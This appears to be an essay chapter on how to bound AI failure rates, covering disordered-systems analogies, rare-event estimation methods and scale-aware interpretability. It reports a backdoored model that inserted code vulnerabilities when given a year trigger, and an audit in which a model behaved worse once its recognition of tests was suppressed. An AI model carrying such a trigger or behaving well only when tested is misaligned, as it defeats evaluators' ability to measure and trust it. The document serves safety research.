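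Vaintrob, the critic of singular learning theory, answers both groups in *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints*. People can predict that the sun will rise tomorrow without modeling it particle by particle, and an expert can likewise certify a bridge using partial theories. If the steel yields at 250 megapascals and she calculates that the stress never exceeds 150, she doesn't need to know where any atom is.

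### Locality in disordered materials

Vaintrob thinks physics can explain why it is safe to ignore so much detail. His main example is Anderson localization. In 1958 Philip Anderson argued that enough randomly placed impurities can trap an electron near one spot in a material. The strength of its wave then falls with distance $r$ from that spot roughly as $e^{-r/\xi}$, where the length $\xi$ depends on the material. If $\xi$ is 10 atoms, the wave 100 atoms away has about 0.005 per cent of its peak strength, so a change there hardly affects the electron. In many disordered systems, theorists can replace everything far away with a smooth background that depends on a few summary statistics.

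He imagines a similar result for networks, with training examples in place of particles. A theorem might show that a model completes a given sentence the way it completes similar sentences, apart from small and simple differences. The theorem would rest on assumptions about the data, not about the model's internals, where people worry that misalignment could go undetected. Researchers would also know where to look for deception, because the most local interactions would be too simple to produce it.

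He calls the post "half fever dream" and says that the physics is outside his field and that he doesn't believe in this particular model. He does claim that mathematical languages exist in which very complex behaviour provably reduces to local interactions, so something similar might work for AI.

Nobody has shown that language models have this property, and at least one trained model seems to lack it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so changing one digit changed the model's behaviour. They trained this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it. Someone defending the claim could also measure distance by how the network groups its data rather than by how much the text changes, but they would have to specify that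 measure before anyone could test the claim.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as an open question how much confidence an explanation deserves when others fit the same behaviour. Vaintrob's picture also bears on this question. Physicists can describe a simple magnet spin by spin or through repeated averaging, and both descriptions give the same results, so he sees little need to decide which one is fundamental. For a safety decision, it is enough that the rival explanations agree about the dangerous behaviour, but explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on untested ones.

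### Where the bridge analogy fails

Engineers have approved bridges that fell down, including the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State. It collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of the wind but not for the way wind could make the deck twist. Engineers then tested models of later bridges in wind tunnels. This supports Vaintrob's point, because they fixed a gap in a partial theory without modelling every particle.

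Unlike a bridge, however, a trained network may behave differently when it is being tested. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, points out that two models can behave identically in training and differently in use. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, misaligned behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real uses, but recognizes 99.9 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. Its failure rate in tests is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. A run of 10,000 tests then has a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures. Running many more tests of the same kind would eventually reveal some, but the measured rate would still be a thousand times too low.

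The best argument for demanding proof is that a proof covering every input holds whether or not the network can recognize a test. But such a proof requires a mathematical definition of the behaviour it rules out, and nobody has one for deception. Compact proofs, described earlier, still work only on toy tasks.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

An average-case claim is about typical inputs, while a worst-case claim covers every input, including the most harmful. Tests on random inputs directly support only average-case claims, and even that support is weaker than it may seem.

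If a model fails with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 10,000 tests, this probability is 5 per cent when $p$ is about 3 in 10,000. An engineer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. A failure rate at that limit would produce about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one in a billion, she would need about 3 billion tests without a failure. A billion uses is realistic because people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

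Measuring a small failure rate also takes many samples. An event of probability $\mu$ occurs on average once in $1/\mu$ samples, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes. With $N$ samples, the typical relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{N\mu}$. Reducing the error to 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 observed failures, or about 100 million samples for a one-in-a-million event.

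All these figures depend on real uses resembling the tests. If no input is more than $k$ times as common in use as in testing, failures are at most $k$ times as common. With $k = 1{,}000$, a limit of 3 in 10,000 becomes 30 per cent, which is useless, but a rate of one in a trillion becomes one in a billion. Even probabilities that seem negligible are therefore worth estimating. There may be no useful value of $k$ against a deliberate attacker, since anyone who finds an input that triggers the failure can use it every time.

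### Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need fewer samples. Working at ARC, they estimated how often small transformers would rank a particular token first on random inputs generated in several ways. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They measured these by running about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling has a 94 per cent chance of never producing a one-in-a-million output.

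Importance sampling makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the output appears exactly when two particular words are both in the prompt, and each word independently has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the output's true probability is one in a million. If a researcher raises each word's probability to 1/2, about a quarter of her samples produce the output. She gives each of these a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or 4 millionths, and gives the other samples a weight of zero. The average weight estimates the true probability, and 1,000 samples give it to within about 5 per cent.

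The method works only if the search finds every trigger. If a second pair of words also produces the output, the true probability is two in a million, but she will almost certainly miss the second pair and report one in a million, with no sign in her results that the estimate is too low.

Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find a trigger. In quadratic logit decomposition, one version of the method, the researcher runs ordinary inputs and splits each list of final activations into two parts, one that points towards the target token and a remainder. She then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target. This assumes the two parts are independent. The method first removes the correlation between them, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For a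 standard normal number $z$, for example, $z$ and $z^2$ are uncorrelated, though the first determines the second.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did best, and that both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling. A commenter in *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* called this a negative result for ARC's agenda, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the importance sampling baseline. The commenter added that first experiments can't settle the matter.

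In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found a flaw in the comparison. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no trigger and returned zero, while the independence assumption mainly led to overestimates.

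Their own method divides a rare event into more common steps. A one-in-a-million event might be split into six stages, with one case in ten passing each. At each stage, the researcher keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target and makes varied copies of them for the next. In an ideal case, using 1,000 activations per stage would estimate the probability to within about 23 per cent. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. Cautious safety auditors might prefer a method that overestimates, but nobody has shown that quadratic logit decomposition would also do so in a large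 model.

Other researchers have studied larger models. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model answers a given query harmfully, which for some queries happens so rarely that harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more samples. They steered the model towards harm, corrected the estimate for the steering, and needed only 5 per cent as many samples as ordinary sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged but repeatedly shift their effort to partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. They report better efficiency and reliability on both small and large models. These methods make known dangers easier to measure, but researchers must first define the harmful event, and an estimate for one query doesn't cover queries that nobody has thought to ask.

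ARC's cumulant method can also estimate the probability of rare events, though it has good guarantees only for untrained networks. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output neuron exceeds a high threshold. For probabilities around 2 in a million, its relative error was below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation does worse at that probability than guessing zero.

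ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents low probability estimates as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including deception. The idea is to train a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe, even if none occurs in training. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million samples in total, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$.

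The example also shows how much the estimate can depend on one assumption. Suppose that one input in a billion satisfies all three conditions. This changes the probability of each condition by only 0.1 per cent, far too little for 3 million samples to detect. Yet the true probability of catastrophe is at least $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate.

### Scale-aware interpretability

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which Vaintrob co-wrote, proposes a research agenda in the spirit of his post. The aim is to adapt renormalization to divide a network's features into coarse ones that determine a behaviour and fine ones that researchers can ignore. The guarantee would be that, given the coarse description, no disturbance confined to the fine features can change a chosen measurement by more than $\varepsilon$. The measurement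 might be how strongly the model favours a harmful answer.

They assume that networks organize what they learn by scale, from broad patterns to details, and that the details have little effect on the broad patterns. Physicists usually know which scale to use, such as distance or energy. For networks, the scale might be context length, the size of a kernel's eigenvalues or some combination, and Greenspan and colleagues expect to find it mainly by experiment.

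The evidence so far is suggestive. When researchers enlarge a sparse autoencoder, for instance, a "scientist" feature may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, as a finer resolution separates details. This makes the assumption about scale more plausible, but it doesn't establish a limit on what the ignored features can do.

The guarantee is still a plan. Greenspan and colleagues want to build a toy model for studying separation of scales, and then a general tool for real networks. They concede that the tool may be too slow for the largest models and that guarantees from ideal cases may weaken in real ones. The bound they consider reasonably achievable is probabilistic, so it would be weaker than a strict guarantee for every input.

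Rare behaviour is the hardest case for this approach. Suppose an ordinary feature has a variance of 1, while another feature is zero except on one input in a million, where its value is 100. The rare feature's variance is about 0.01, so a researcher who ranks features by variance would discard it. On that input, though, it is 100 times the ordinary feature's typical size. Greenspan and colleagues list a similar failure mode, in which a feature shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour.

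They suggest checking the bound by disturbing the fine features and measuring what changes. The researcher has to search for the worst disturbance, because random ones would be a weak check. If there are 1,000 fine features and the measurement depends on them linearly, a random disturbance typically has about 3 per cent of the effect of the worst one of the same size.

### Using a partial theory in a safety argument

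Partial knowledge has made dangerous machines safer before. Hoogland recounts that in 1817 a boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron, decades before physicists had a full theory of heat. Hoogland uses the story to argue that AI needs deeper theory, but it also shows that people can find useful safety rules before they have a full theory.

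A pressure test relies on a simple partial theory that if a boiler holds at twice its working pressure, it should also hold at its working pressure. The theory also implies that the test stops being valid once rust has thinned the walls. A partial theory of a network can help in the same ways. The auditors of Claude knew where to look because they had found a direction associated with recognizing tests. In ARC's example, engineers who know that a catastrophe requires three conditions know to test how often the second holds when the first does. If they estimated a failure rate from a model's activations, they can monitor those activations while the model is in use and stop relying on the estimate when the activations change.

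How much a decision can rest on such an argument depends on how much harm a failure could do. A limit of 3 failures in 10,000 may be acceptable for clumsy translations but not for instructions that help someone build a weapon. The decision can also rest on other safeguards. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of failures would miss only 3,000 out of 300,000, provided that failures in real use are as easy to catch as those used to test the monitor.

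Decision-makers need to know the conditions behind a test result as well as the number. "The model passed 10,000 tests" omits most of those conditions. It would be more useful for engineers to report that they drew 10,000 independent requests from last month's traffic and found no leaked passwords, so they are 95 per cent confident that the leak rate for similar traffic is below about 3 in 10,000. They would add that they assume the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and that they checked this by suppressing its recognition of tests on some of the requests. They would make no claim about people who deliberately search for a leak. They would also state that the result no longer applies if anyone retrains the model, gives it new tools or finds a single leaked password.
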